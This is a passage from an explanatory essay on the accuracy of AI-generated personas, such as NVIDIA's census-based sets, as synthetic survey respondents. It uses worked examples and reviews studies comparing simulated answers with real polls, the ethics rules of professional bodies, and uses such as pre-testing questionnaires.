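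The network leaves out some connections. NVIDIA states that it treats occupation as independent of ZIP code once education, age and sex are known:

P(occupation | ZIP code, education, age, sex) = P(occupation | education, age, sex)

Suppose that, among men of a certain age and education, 20% live in the countryside, where 11% of them farm, and 80% live in cities, where 1% do. Farmers are then 3% of the group, and 27% of these farmers live in cities. Under NVIDIA's assumption, 3% of the men in each place farm, so 80% of the farmers live in cities. The set has the right number of farmers and the right number of city dwellers, but it wrongly puts most of the farmers in cities.

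The American set is also less useful for a persona audit than its size suggests. NVIDIA says it represents ethnicity better than earlier persona sets, but the published list of fields includes neither race nor ethnicity, so an auditor would have to infer them from names or the text on cultural background. The set also represents adults, not just workers, so an auditor would have to remove anyone who is retired or unemployed before comparing it with Table 11.

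The language model generates many of the details a survey might ask about. For example, it writes the health description in response to a prompt for "very specific health conditions". The number of personas with diabetes would therefore depend on how often the model mentioned diabetes, even if the share of personas of each age and in each occupation matched the census exactly.

NVIDIA mainly uses the personas to add variety to training data, for instance by having a model play a different user in each practice conversation. That requires good coverage more than exact proportions. But NVIDIA also suggests using them for "what-if" simulations in policy or market forecasting, which require the personas to answer as the population would.

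### Correct shares with wrong answers

Suppose that a set has exactly the right share of people in every demographic group. The error in its overall result is then

Σ (Nₕ/N) × (average answer of personas in group h − average answer of real people in group h)

This bias has the same form as the bias that remains after post-stratification, except that the answers come from the model instead of respondents. Giving each group its correct share reduces the bias only if the model's answers are right or its errors in different groups happen to cancel.

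The invented survey of pharmacists' working hours shows both possibilities. Here two models each supply answers for a set that matches the profession's true mix of gender and age:

| Group | Share of pharmacists | Really work part-time | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 45 | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Women 45 and over | 25% | 30% | 45% | 10% |
| Men under 45 | 15% | 20% | 35% | 0% |
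| Men 45 and over | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Everyone | 100% | 30.5% | 45.5% | 30.5% |

Model A's personas are in the right proportions, but it overstates part-time work by 15 points in every group and therefore overall. The 200 real pharmacists in the earlier example included far too few young women, yet their unweighted result was more accurate, at 5.5 points off.

Model B gets the overall figure exactly right but every group wrong by between 10 and 30 points, so an auditor who compared only the totals would find no error. The model also removes most of the disagreement within groups. For a yes-or-no question, the variance within a group is the share who say yes multiplied by the share who say no. Averaged over the four groups, it is 0.187 for the real pharmacists and 0.079 for model B. Model B gives every man the same answer, which resembles modal generation. Smith found at Pew that synthetic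 respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, which suggests that real models make errors like model B's.

### When a model writes more of the persona

A longer description makes a persona seem more like an individual, but it can also move the answers further from those of real people. In the NeurIPS position paper *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated opinion surveys and the 2024 US presidential election with several types of persona, which differed in how much of the description a language model had written. As the model's contribution grew, the simulated answers moved politically to the left. With one type, the Democrats won every state, including the 31 that Donald Trump actually won.

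Li and colleagues conclude that the field needs a rigorous science of persona generation, and they have released about a million personas for others to study. Their result is especially a problem for census-based sets, because the added text could change the vote even if every census attribute was correct.

Information from real people seems more helpful than invented detail. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, simulated people based on a real person's survey answers gave more varied responses than those based on demographics alone. The improvement is not reliable, though. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, adding voter records and real attitudes to the prompts improved predictions of the 2026 midterm vote but worsened predictions of Trump's approval rating. An earlier Verasight report, *Synthetic Sampling Report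 II* by Morris, Leff and Enns, compared such simulations with a survey of 1,500 adults and found they were off by 11.3 percentage points on immigration. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in results like these.

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) also found little benefit from personas. The study gave two open models the characteristics of American participants in the World Values Survey. Across more than 70,000 answers, the personas did not clearly improve the overall match with the participants' real answers, and often made it worse. They hardly changed the results for most questions, but badly distorted them for a few questions and some small groups.

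### Tests against real surveys

Kim and Cho tested NVIDIA's Korean personas. They drew about 8,000 personas for each of two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Korean model EXAONE, and had the model answer as each persona. The questions, in Korean, were about habits such as using YouTube or generative AI. They weighted the answers by sex and age and compared them with a national probability survey of 8,693 people. The average error was between 14 and 19 percentage points. A random sample of only seven people has an average error of about 16 points on an evenly split yes-or-no question.

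Gemini's errors followed a stereotype about age, while EXAONE's were consistent with a tendency to agree with whatever the question proposed. Timing may explain part of the error, because use of generative AI was changing quickly and Gemini overestimated it for 2024. That rapid change makes the survey a harder test than one about stable habits.

Kim and Cho then used 30% of the real answers, from roughly 2,600 people, to correct the personas' answers. Within groups defined by sex and age, the average error fell from 18.3 to 4.9 points for Gemini and from 15.1 to 4.4 for EXAONE. But an estimate from the same real answers without any personas was off by only 3.6 points. The corrected personas improved on a better estimator that also used only real answers when there were fewer than about 250 to 860 real answers, and by at most 2.3 points. Kim and Cho conclude that such panels "are not survey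 substitutes".

Newer models do better on ordinary opinion polls. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured 16 models by the number of randomly selected people who would be equally accurate on average:

r = V / G

In the ratio r = V/G, V is the average variance of one person's answer and G is the model's average squared error. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, r ranged from 7 to 49. For an evenly split yes-or-no question, that corresponds to typical errors of about 19 and 7 percentage points. The best model was about as accurate as a poll of 49 people. Asking it again, even with a million personas, would not help much, because its error on a given question is mostly fixed.

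Bang and colleagues obtained these results mostly by asking each model for the percentages directly. Simulating a panel of 16 personas was not consistently more accurate, so a researcher who wants only the overall percentages may not need personas. Combining models barely helped. On older surveys, all 16 models together were as informative as 25 respondents, and the best model alone was as informative as 23. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best model was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

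On questions from a weekly US poll, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 predicted the answers of demographic and political groups about as accurately as surveying 27 members of each group would. Assuming that every group answered like the whole public was as accurate as surveying 15. Women and men mostly gave similar answers, however, and for broad groups like these the assumption was as accurate as surveying 179 respondents, compared with 34 for the best model.

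Simulated answers can be accurate on average but vary too little. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 simulated 1,271 participants in a survey of the Baltimore area, using their demographics and earlier answers to 258 questions. The researchers registered its predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had answered them, which rules out memorised results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median error in a question's average was 0.06. But the average variance was 0.06 among the simulated participants and 0.10 among the 1,161 real ones. A census-based set has no earlier answers to draw on, so its answers might vary even less.

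Relationships between answers are even harder to reproduce. According to *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a 2024 audit by Bisbee and colleagues found that effects were reversed in roughly a third of cases. A study might then report that older people favour a policy more when they favour it less. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites research in which neither personas nor further training reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. It also cites a study in which a conventional statistical model matched the best simulated respondents.

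### What survey organisations allow

In March 2026 the news site Axios published a figure on how many people trust their doctors and nurses. The article did not at first disclose that the figure came from AI-generated personas made by the start-up Aaru (New Statesman, 2026).

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, amended its code of ethics three months later. Under the amended *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only human beings count as respondents, and researchers should not use words such as "poll" or "survey" for AI-generated data. They must identify AI-generated cases, explain how they produced them and report the number of human responses.

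In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, an AAPOR task force (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) prefers "synthetic responses" to "synthetic samples" because the method "is not a sampling design". The task force regards replacing human respondents entirely as particularly risky. It also suspects that synthetic responses are least accurate for the populations that cost most to reach, where a cheap substitute is most tempting. Bang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since even their best model was worth only 13 to 17 human respondents on Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and a set of global opinion questions.

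Polling organisations set slightly different limits on the use of AI-generated responses. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, its methods chief, Courtney Kennedy, says that Pew interviews only real people and studies AI respondents purely as an experiment. She thinks AI may get better at imitating answers, but argues that the purpose of polling is to ask people for their views. The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne leaves AI-generated polls out of its collection and gives its reasons in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026).

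Gallup is more open to the technique. Marlar and Ritter's *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* describes a partnership with the company Simile to build simulated people from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel. Early results were close enough to the human answers for Gallup to continue, but it will not use simulated answers for its published population estimates. These organisations depend on interviewing people for their income or reputation, but independent academic tests have found the same weaknesses.

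### Tasks that tolerate the errors

Choosing between draft questions requires less accuracy than measuring opinion. In the Baltimore study, GPT-4.1 ranked the 22 questions by average answer fairly well (its ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the real order). It was better at predicting which questions would divide city from county residents (0.88). A survey team could use such a ranking to decide which questions to pilot. But the model did not reliably predict which questions would produce varied answers (0.31), so the team could not rely on it to find questions that nearly everyone answers alike.

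Simulated answers can also supplement a small survey. If n people answer a question and a model is worth r respondents, the best combination on average is

combined estimate = (n × survey result + r × model's prediction) / (n + r)

Suppose 50 people answer, 60% of them say yes, and a model worth 31 respondents predicts 50%. The combined estimate is 56%, which is on average about as accurate as a survey of 81 people. With 1,000 respondents, the same model would add only 3% to the survey's effective size. The researcher also has to estimate r from similar questions with known answers.

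Giving a model the public's actual overall survey result makes it much more useful for estimating how groups differ. When Bang and colleagues included the whole public's answers in the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for individual groups were as informative as answers from 163 respondents, compared with 27 without them. The model tends to make similar errors for a group and for the whole public, so knowing the true overall figure lets it correct both. The method still requires a survey of real people, but not a large sample from every group.

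Simulated respondents don't need accurate opinions to test the mechanics of a questionnaire. Rothschild and colleagues suggest having them complete a draft repeatedly to find broken skip patterns, such as one that leads to a retired person being asked about their current employer. The personas need to include a retired person for this test, but retired people don't have to make up the right share of the set.
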